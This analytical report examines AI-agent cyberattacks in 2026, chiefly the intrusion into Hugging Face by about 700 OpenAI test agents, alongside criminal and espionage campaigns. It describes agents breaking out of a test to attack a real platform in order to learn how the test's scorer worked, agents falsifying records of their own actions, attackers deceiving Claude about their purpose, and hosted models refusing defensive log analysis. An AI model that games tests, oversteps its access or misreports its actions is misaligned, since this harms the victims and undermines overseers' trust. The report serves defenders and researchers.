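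About 700 agents took part in the attack. The recovered actions average only 25 per agent over four and a half days, so the scale came from many agents working at once rather than any one agent's speed. When one agent found a method that worked, the others could reuse it immediately. The agents also put much of their effort into coordination. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, about four times the number of actions in Hugging Face's log.

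The agents in the Chinese espionage campaign GTG-1002 made several requests a second at their peak, not thousands, as some retellings wrongly claim. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one from Hugging Face. It looks much faster, since three requests a second would be 180 a minute, but it is a peak rather than an average over several days, and one action in Hugging Face's log is not the same as one request.

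High request rates also predate AI agents. A conventional scanner can send far more requests per second without any AI, and most of those requests achieve nothing. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets, despite the campaign's pace.

### From entry to control

The time from entry to control matters more to defenders, because it limits how long they have to react. OpenAI calculated that its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

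Hugging Face's timeline suggests that the agents had much of that access sooner. They first ran code on a production server at 16:07 on 11 July. According to noze, they had full control of an underlying machine by 19:53, and at 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters. That was about six and a half hours after they first ran code. OpenAI's longer figure seems to cover the time up to the early hours of 12 July, when agents showed they could also change parts of the infrastructure.

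The agents were fast partly because of a mistake by Hugging Face. The stolen credential belonged to a shared account that a set-up error had given full administrator rights. A human attacker who found the same credential could have used it just as quickly, so attack times depend on how well the victim has set up its systems as well as on the attacker's skill.

The agents took much longer to get in than to take control. Nearly 62 hours, more than half of the whole period, passed between the first recorded action and the first code on a production server. For much of that time the agents were preparing on other companies' services, where Hugging Face's staff could not have seen them.

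The criminals in GTG-50014, the group with suspected links to ShinyHunters, took about three hours to get from one developer's stolen token to complete control of the victim's cloud systems, Anthropic reports. In another case, they went from first access at a software company to stealing data in bulk within hours. This does not show that they were faster than OpenAI's agents, because they already had a working credential when they started.

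After breaching an online software provider, agents working for the same group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. That is about one a minute, which an ordinary program could easily manage. The theft was serious because the tokens belonged to more than 40 organisations.

Experienced human attackers have also taken over networks within hours, so these times alone don't measure how much agents help attackers. To measure that, someone would have to compare the same attackers with and without agents against similar victims.

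### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In one criminal campaign, agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the campaign in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI.

The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used its machines to run a group of AI agents. He had built the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks for scanning other systems and collecting credentials from them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents fixed technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

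ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the six hours covered planning, building and running the campaign. That is more impressive than six hours spent running a tool that took months to write. But the attacker had prepared the playbooks beforehand, and the break-in that gave him the machines also seems to have happened before the six hours began.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the agents took more than five credentials a minute. An attacker still has to use a stolen credential to break in, and some of these may have expired or opened nothing of value. The number of credentials stolen is therefore not comparable with the number of companies breached in other campaigns.

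John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). He is probably right about this kind of attack, since few organisations could notice a theft, identify the stolen credentials and replace them all in an afternoon. Victims may still have time to prevent the worst damage, because the thief has to use or sell the credentials before their owners replace them.

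### 1,200 websites in three weeks

The campaign with the most known targets became public in October 2026. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes how Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it by searching the internet for control panels of Cairn, an open-source harness that attackers had adapted to hacking. Many users had left their panels open without a password. More than 20 of these open panels seemed to belong to criminals, and Fagerland could watch their attacks through them as they happened.

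Fourteen of the panels belonged to one Chinese-speaking attacker or group and listed over 1,100 attack projects. Reuters' *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), based on Reuters' and Fagerland's reviews of the records, reports more than 1,200 websites attacked and more than 100 companies breached since 25 September. The first total may be lower because it counts projects rather than websites.

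The attacker did very little of the work. His instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Another program apparently supplied the targets, busy online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, after checking that each accepted orders. The agents, running on DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, then looked for a way in. Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted lasting access to payment systems to make money from them later. In Cairn, agents post their discoveries to a board that all the agents on the project can read, and a person can add hints.

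Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the break-ins. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for the company's other systems and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported running commands on the server. A conventional scanner would normally have stopped after checking the main application for known flaws.

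The agents broke into about 8% of the websites, and a successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. A hundred successes at 23 hours each take 2,300 hours, and three weeks have only 504, so on average at least four or five of the successful attacks were running at any moment. If the failed attacks took as long, about 55 attacks were running at once. Because the attacks ran in parallel, no single agent had to be quick, and 23 hours is longer than the median time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

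The severity of the breaches is less clear. Deere, a farm equipment maker and one of the victims, told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged that they had been breached, but the other victims did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker had taken. The total of more than 100 is therefore based largely on the panels' records, and agents sometimes report successes that did not happen.

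Several other campaigns in 2026 reached many victims at once. Reuters also reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security documented a series of attacks in which agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days that July. Tenable sells security products, but it attributes the account to Taiwan's digital ministry.

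Wide searches can also achieve little. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign in which an agent's first attempts failed because of how the target was set up. The agent then searched ten product families for known flaws on its own and picked seven to pursue, but Unit 42 found that the campaign had limited impact.

### What does a successful attack cost?

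Fagerland estimated that the October campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which is about $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports around $5 per project. This fits the same total, since the attacker made about twelve attempts for each success, at $4 or $5 per attempt.

Breaking into a chosen company could cost more than $50, or be impossible. The attacker could ignore the roughly 1,100 websites where his agents failed, and some of those may have been too well defended to break into no matter how many more times the agents tried. The estimate also leaves out the cost of servers and the attacker's time.

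Controlled tests with harder targets have cost more. GPT-5.5's working exploits on ExploitGym cost roughly $260 each, including failed attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run through the UK's hardest test network cost $168, and Epoch AI's exploits for Firefox cost about $1,000 each. All of these are cheap compared with several days of a specialist's work.

Low costs make smaller victims worth attacking. A criminal who hires a skilled hacker for a week needs to make more from the victim than the hacker's fee. If each successful break-in costs $50, a small shop is worth attacking if the average break-in brings in more than $50 plus the cost of turning the access into money. That second cost may now be the larger one, because criminals still have to sell stolen data or persuade victims to pay.

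Some attackers do not pay for the tokens they use. The criminals in GTG-50014 stole keys to AI services from their victims and ran more attacks at the victims' expense, in one case using a single key for roughly three weeks. Anthropic found that GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist, switched to a victim's keys automatically and later attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. The limit for such attackers is how many working keys they can steal before the owners or the AI companies notice.

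### How much time do defenders have?

The published times all look alarming, but they cover different parts of an attack.

| Attack | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, one cloud environment | Attacker has a stolen token | Full administrative control | About 3 hours |
| Google's credential campaign | Planning begins | Thousands of credentials taken | Under 6 hours |
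| Hugging Face | Agents run code on one server | Control across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| October website campaign | Agents begin probing a website | Agents get in | About 23 hours |

A company that needs a full day to react would typically have been too late in all four cases. In the October campaign, a company that reacted slightly faster could have stopped the break-in if it had noticed the probing at once and recognised it as more than the routine scanning every public website receives.

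Hugging Face and OpenAI both received warnings during the summer, but neither acted on them quickly enough.

| Alert | How late it came | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: scanning inside OpenAI's research network | One day after agents first took administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI let the test continue |
| 5 July: outage of that server | Nine days after the same event | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed testing two days later |
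| July: signals from several of Hugging Face's security tools | While the attack was under way | Hugging Face shut the agents out about 46 hours after they first ran code on a production server |
| 19 July: unusual account activity at OpenAI | Eleven days after the agents reached the internet | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In most of these cases, as on 27 June, the tools worked but people failed to draw the right conclusion. noze reports that the system at Hugging Face gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody connected them in time. The agents had controlled several clusters for at least 33 hours by the time of their last action.

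The timing may have hurt Hugging Face too. The agents first ran code on its production servers on a Saturday, and the company shut them out on the Monday. Agents work nights and weekends at no extra cost, but a company has to pay people to watch its network during those hours.

OpenAI moved faster once it understood what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used to communicate. But according to OpenAI's report, it did not find and shut down the last running version of the research model's family until 29 July. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to raise such alerts sooner, but an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the agents.

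Platforms could let software cut off suspicious accounts without waiting for a person, which could have saved Hugging Face many hours. But the software would also lock out legitimate users whenever it was wrong, a serious problem for a platform whose customers routinely run unusual programs.

### Do defenders fix flaws fast enough?

AI has also increased the number of flaws defenders must handle. By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

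The steady share means that attackers still ignore nearly all the flaws that people and AI systems find. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, about twice what the same share would have been in 2025. Defenders therefore have a larger number of dangerous flaws to fix, and more harmless ones to sort through first. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws, and VulnCheck can count only the attacks that someone has noticed.

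Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4%, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. The figure does not show how long a typical repair takes, since many of the reports may have been recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger. But it suggests that maintainers, often volunteers, now limit how quickly flaws are fixed.

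An attacker can use a released fix to build an exploit, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox, so releasing a fix does not end the danger. According to The Hacker News' *Threat Intelligence* (2026), Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were already using agents to build and run exploits this way.

Most of GTG-50014's intrusions began with exposed or stolen credentials, so faster repairs would not have stopped them. The owner has to find and replace such a credential before an attacker uses it. In the group's fastest published case, the owner had about three hours before the attacker controlled everything.

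## What can the attacked platform's report show about the model behind an attack?

An attacked platform can usually show in detail what an intruder did on its systems, and sometimes that the intruder was an AI agent, but rarely which model the agent ran on. Hugging Face published its first notice about the July 2026 intrusion before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. It correctly concluded that agents had run the attack from start to finish, but both of its guesses about the model were wrong.

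### What a victim can and cannot see

A platform's records can show which commands ran on its machines and when, which accounts and credentials the intruder used, and what data the intruder reached. They also include unsuccessful actions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log did not advance the attack.

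A victim cannot see most of the attacker's side of the operation, including the model, its instructions, which safeguards were active and how much the attacker spent on computing. It also cannot see failed attempts against other organisations, or agents that never attacked anyone. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not tell from its records whether those 700 were all of the agents or a small fraction of them, and any estimate of how readily the models attack depends heavily on that fraction.

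The records also do not show who, if anyone, was giving orders. At Hugging Face, the agents used the accounts of ordinary users whose credentials had leaked, and the attack came through the container of a Modal customer with no known part in it. In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, people approved the important steps in their sessions with Claude, which the victims could not see. The activity on a victim's network might have looked much the same if nobody had approved anything.

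A victim can underestimate its losses at first. In a notice on 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still assessing the effect on customers. Investigators later found that the agents had reached a store of 136 keys and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach thinks the notice's level of certainty was right at the time.

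### How the first notice held up

| Point | Hugging Face on 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown; either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI research model, with some use of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harness | Appeared to be a security-research harness | OpenAI's set-up for running ExploitGym |
| Number of agents | No figure | About 700 |
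| Duration | Agents spread through internal systems over a weekend | Recorded actions cover four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July |
| Purpose | None given | To pass a test, mainly by learning how its scorer worked |
| Human direction | An autonomous agent system ran the attack "end to end" | OpenAI's staff started the test, but nobody directed the intrusion |

A jailbroken model is one whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Both of Hugging Face's guesses assumed that an outsider was misusing a model someone else had built, which was sensible because most attacks known by then were of that kind. In fact, a developer was testing its own models and had reduced their safeguards itself.

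Hugging Face was right that the attacker was not bound by the usual restrictions. But on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. Anyone who cited the notice that week as evidence about open-weight models was therefore relying on a guess.

The guess about the harness was closer, since the agents were working on a hacking test. Hugging Face did not explain its reasoning, but part of its evidence came from the application on Modal, which someone had set up for another hacking test. The agents had broken into that application, and it was not their harness, so if Hugging Face inferred a security-research harness from it, the guess was partly lucky.

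The judgement that agents ran the whole attack was correct, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to prove it. Thousands of actions at all hours made it very unlikely that a person was choosing each one. Without those records, though, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that someone picked the target or sent the agents a new instruction every few hours, because either could have happened without leaving a trace on its machines.

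Hugging Face could not count the agents even after OpenAI began to help. Its timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes, still refers to "the agent" in the singular. The figure of 700 came a month later from an investigation with access to the agents' messages and transcripts. Hundreds of agents that share credentials, tools and a base on one machine can leave much the same traces as one very busy agent.

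Purpose is also hard to infer from actions. The agents could have opened the five datasets to find the test's solutions, as Hugging Face concluded, or to find clues about the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues concluded from the chains of thought.

Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Forlini reports. His evidence was that the agent made all its destructive requests to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. This suggests that the agents did not intend to cause damage, but a thief trying to avoid attention might be just as careful. The agents also changed a private code repository, which was less cautious.

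### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims. While shutting the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from the Modal customer's container, which they had used as a base. It then matched these logs with its own records, including those from the servers that process datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, gives a total of 17,613 actions.

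Two sets of records make the account more reliable. If the outside log contains a command and one of Hugging Face's servers recorded its effect at the same time, the command almost certainly ran. But Hugging Face's own records didn't cover what the agents did to other services. The agents had full control of the container that held the outside log, so they could have deleted or changed entries. This is a real possibility, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in OpenAI's test falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

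Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of the attacking agents' encoded traffic, then ran AI agents over the whole log to analyze it. According to Hugging Face, these analysis agents reconstructed the order of events, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

### Why hosted models refused to help

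Hugging Face first tried to use leading hosted models for this analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

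Such refusals are hard to avoid without weakening safeguards. A filter cannot determine from attack code alone whether the sender wants to understand it or use it. The sender's explanation is not enough either, since the operators of GTG-1002 got Claude's help by misleading it about their purpose. A developer could loosen the filters for known defenders it has approved, but a company would need that approval before an attack began.

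Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, gave the same advice four days later.

Hugging Face benefits from interest in open-weight models because it hosts them. But SANS Internet Storm Center also advises companies to keep an open-weight model available, and to test any commercial model on real attack material before they need it. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions another team that had a similar experience with closed models. Small companies will find the advice harder to follow because they may not have the hardware to run a large model.

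### What AI analysis adds, and what it can get wrong

AI makes it practical to examine every event in a log this long. People working without AI might look at a sample or search for known patterns, and could miss one successful action among thousands of failures. AI is also well suited to deciphering encoded traffic, because people can check the result fairly easily by seeing whether the decoded commands make sense.

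An AI's judgement of what an action meant is harder to check. Wijk and colleagues, who left much of their analysis to AI agents, call those agents "often-unreliable". A model they used to search for falsified records missed several cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board. According to the security news site breached.company, the analysing agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which may have made the attackers seem cleverer and better coordinated than they were.

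Hugging Face may have had less trouble of this kind, because commands are easier to interpret than an agent's reasoning, but its notice gives no error rate. A model analyzing the logs could mistake a decoy for real damage or accept an attacker's false claim of success. An attacker who expects an AI to read the logs could also leave text to mislead it. Omissions are especially hard to notice, and Hugging Face's first search missed most of the stolen secrets.

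The corrections Hugging Face made on 30 July were about other people's roles and the contents of the five datasets, not the agents' actions. A log of commands is poor evidence about those roles and contents, whether a person or an AI reads it.

### Which signs point to an agent?

To show that an attacker is an agent, investigators have to rule out a person at a keyboard and a conventional program that follows a script. Speed is evidence against a person, but investigators also need to see the attacker solve unexpected problems, because a script can be fast but is unlikely to do that. An attacker that quickly solves one unexpected problem after another, for hours, is probably an agent.

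*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an attack that the security company Sysdig observed before the Hugging Face intrusion. The intruder broke into a server for building AI applications, moved to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. After one login failed, the intruder took 31 seconds to send a fix that addressed the cause.

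Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to fix the error. That is true of someone writing the fix by hand, but a person who pasted the error into a chatbot might fix it that fast once or twice. The intruder sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code and repeatedly adapted them to the errors it met, which is better evidence of an agent than the one fast repair.

The intruder's code also contained comments explaining each step in plain language. People rarely write these in commands they will use only once, but language models often do, so the comments suggest that a model wrote the code. A person could still have run it, and an attacker could delete or fake such comments. The comments are also an unreliable record of events. According to one, the attacker had already backed up the victim's data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

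The intruder also read text planted on a target and responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This is strong evidence that the intruder was not a conventional scanner. It does not rule out a person, so it is most useful when combined with evidence of the intruder's speed.

Parallel work is weaker evidence on its own. Conventional programs can attack from thousands of machines at once, though they usually do the same thing on each. The evidence is stronger when the attacker pursues different leads on many machines and quickly uses discoveries from one on the others, as at Hugging Face. A team of people can work this way too, but would struggle to keep up the pace day and night.

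These signs don't show how much a person directed the agent. Clark describes the attack as "driven end-to-end" by a language model. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel objects that a human operator still directed the model, as Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*.

AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human* attributes to Sysdig the more specific statement that a person chose the victim, set up the servers and supplied stolen credentials. Clark's report had described the origin of the database credentials as unknown. If a person did all this, the attack counts as supervised operation on the four-step scale. The Hugging Face intrusion was undirected, but the two attacks left many of the same signs.

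### Why these signs rarely identify a model

The signs that distinguish an agent from a person or a script are common to many models. The ransom note in the Sysdig case, for example, gave a Bitcoin address that appears throughout Bitcoin's documentation as a sample. The model may have reproduced it from memory, but many models have probably learned from that documentation. The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark could not tell whether the address came from the model or the operator, because Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions.

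Other clues are no more specific. The intruder searched for keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, which shows what it was trying to steal but not which model it was using. A harness can change how a model writes and works. An attacker may also use several models, as in the October 2026 campaign against online shops.

Investigators also need examples of a model's work to recognise its style. According to breached.company, OpenAI's research model produced about 95% of the activity in the July intrusion. OpenAI had never released that model, so no outsider could have recognised its style.

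Traces of the attacker's infrastructure can be more useful. The LameHug malware queried an online model from the victim's computer, so network records could have shown which service it contacted. OpenAI says the network name of one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation of the July case. It is unclear whether Hugging Face noticed the name, or understood its importance, before OpenAI got in touch on 20 July.

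Such a name can mislead, because intruders often use other people's machines. Anyone who traced the July attack only to its base would have suspected the Modal customer. OpenAI's server was much stronger evidence, because credentials OpenAI had found matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. Even so, the server's name pointed only to the company, and Hugging Face needed OpenAI to identify the models.

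## What can the model developer and outside investigators show?

A developer can usually identify which of its models took part in an attack and often show why the model took a particular step. It has records of the instructions the model received, the text it produced and sometimes its chain of thought. But these records cover only the developer's own models, and the developer chooses what to publish.

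A developer can also connect activity that looks unrelated to each victim. In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, the attackers divided their work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless, but Anthropic could put the pieces together. It could also see when the attackers were working. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the attackers kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

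Outsiders have to take part of Anthropic's attribution to China on trust. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said he could not reveal all the evidence that pointed to China, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model.

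### What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

Anthropic's most quoted claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic cites the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity as evidence. It adds that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if Claude was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person.

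This evidence makes it very unlikely that a person chose every command, but it is much weaker support for a specific percentage of the work done by AI. An agent that reads long files under close supervision would also take in far more text than it writes. Calculating the AI's share from a count of requests requires deciding how many requests one human decision counts as. Anthropic has not published a definition of its figure for the AI's share, and its descriptions of that figure differ.

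| Source | What the AI did 80 to 90 percent of | What one would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report, November 2025 | "all tactical work" | Steps in the attacks |
| The same report, on the human share | "total effort", of which people supplied 10 to 20 percent | Time or labour |
| Graham's written testimony | "campaign tasks" | Tasks, whatever their length |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that "previously required humans" | The hours a human team would have needed |

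These counts could give very different results. If Claude scans a thousand machines and a person then decides which one to attack, Claude has done more than 99% of the actions but only one of the two tasks.

Two worked examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The human share of the time was between about 1% (2 minutes out of 242) and 14% (10 out of 70). In the second, a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes, which gives almost the same range. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, the human share was only 3% to 5% in both examples.

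The 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic assigns to people must therefore measure something other than time in these examples, or include work that the examples leave out. That work could include building the harness, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the whole system. Counting it could raise the human share of the hours to more than half. For example, if Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, its total would be 300 hours, while one engineer who spent eight 40-hour weeks on the harness would have worked 320. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published how long either kind of work took.

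Graham also gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. Ten of those eleven people is about 91%, so this estimate and the disputed percentage may reflect the same rough judgement.

The figure has come to seem more exact as others have repeated it. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed it to the company's "analysis and telemetry", as if Anthropic had measured it directly. It is better read as an informed estimate that Claude carried out most of the steps while people made the main decisions.

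### Could anyone check Anthropic's account?

Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's report, and their best argument was that outsiders could not check it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, so organisations could not tell whether the same attackers had reached them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out that America's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state espionage, so publishing them is possible even in cases this sensitive.

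The critics also found the techniques familiar. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that they were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, made a more serious objection, that without more detail nobody can tell which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. If Claude only started a conventional scanner, counting the scanner's work as Claude's would exaggerate the model's contribution.

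Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, because it supplies its models to security companies and its report advises security teams to try AI for defence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. LeCun had a conflict of interest too, since Meta competed with Anthropic.

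Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Attackers can read public reports and abandon any address or tool listed there, so a company may have good reason to share such details privately first. But an organisation that did not receive them still could not check whether it was a victim, and private sharing gives the public no independent confirmation.

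Public indicators would not have settled the dispute over the percentage anyway. An address or a file signature can help confirm that a campaign took place and identify whom it reached, but it cannot show whether a person or a model chose each step. To show that, Anthropic would have had to release a sample of the attackers' sessions, with dangerous details removed and each decision labelled as human or AI. Easterly asked for something similar, including prompts, code samples and failures.

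Anthropic and its critics disagree less about the techniques. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques and that Claude contributed speed and scale. A familiar attack can still do more harm if one operator can run it against 30 organisations.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, had a more basic doubt. According to heise, he did not think the attackers had got AI models "to do what nobody else can do". That objection is weaker now because Lin and colleagues' harness beat nine of ten professionals on a real university network later in 2025, so other people could also get models to do much of this work.

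Anthropic disclosed that attackers had fooled Claude, that Claude had invented results, and that most of the attacks had failed. Its commercial interest does not explain these admissions, so they are easier to believe than a percentage that makes Claude look powerful and that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

### Which cases do developers report?

A developer can report only the misuse it notices, and it usually publishes only some of that. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were unusual. They covered seven kinds of harm, including hacking, scams, surveillance and weapons development. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

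Public reports of misuse therefore lag behind the strongest models, partly because Mythos 5 came out around June 2026 and the cases end in August. That left little time for attackers to adopt the model and for Anthropic to detect and investigate them.

Anthropic also says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The absence of hacking cases is consistent with that, but it could also be because attackers avoided the strongest models, expecting closer monitoring, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. At least one criminal wanted such a model, since the extortionist in GTG-50020 tried to access an unreleased Claude model.

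The 2026 report is easier to check than the 2025 one. For GTG-20006, the Russian espionage case, Anthropic names the group's malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise. It also notes that Microsoft had described in July, two months earlier, how the group attacked hotel Wi-Fi guests. The two companies see different parts of an attack, so their agreement is better evidence than either account alone. That agreement supports Anthropic's description of how the hotel attacks worked, but not its description of how much of the work AI did.

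### Which of OpenAI's models did what?

OpenAI's records showed how far each model was responsible for the July 2026 intrusion, which Hugging Face's logs could not show.

| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacking agents | About 95% | About 5% |
| Role in the break-in | Found the main way in and extended it | Mostly repeated steps that other agents had shared |
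| Furthest access | Several clusters, private code and internal messaging | One production server |
| Availability | OpenAI never planned to release it | On sale, with safeguards that these agents lacked |

OpenAI describes what several Sol agents did. One confirmed that some leaked credentials worked, and it created a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated a known attack on a different production server and collected temporary credentials there. Those credentials let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. A third took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. None of this required a new discovery, but the access was unauthorised. The agents used a model that OpenAI sells, running with fewer safeguards than customers get.

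Sol agents also seem to have joined the attack less readily than research-model agents. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of about 700 attackers, about 35 of its agents took part, or roughly three in ten of those on the board, compared with about six in ten for the research model. The comparison is rough because the agents had different budgets and start times. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched, so outsiders cannot work out how often each model attacked overall.

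The two models are similar in size, so size probably does not explain the difference. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also trained the model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, and the model may have learned to look for both.

Outsiders cannot test this explanation. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had already cut off access to it when they arrived. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the model from the investigators' report, to protect its intellectual property.

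OpenAI never meant to release the research model, but this is only partly reassuring. The model behind the separate attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI says the two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report contains no code snippets and does not give the exact prompt. OpenAI did not reply to her question about the prompt. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told each agent to use only one intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The exact wording could still matter, since OpenAI found in its own experiments that a different harness and system prompt could cut the rate of such attacks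 a hundredfold.

### How much could the outside investigators see?

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read agents' messages and chains of thought and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and how the agents reasoned and collaborated. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

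The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had handled its own investigation, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents had attacked anyone unconnected with the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Their study therefore cannot be used to clear or blame OpenAI on any of these points.

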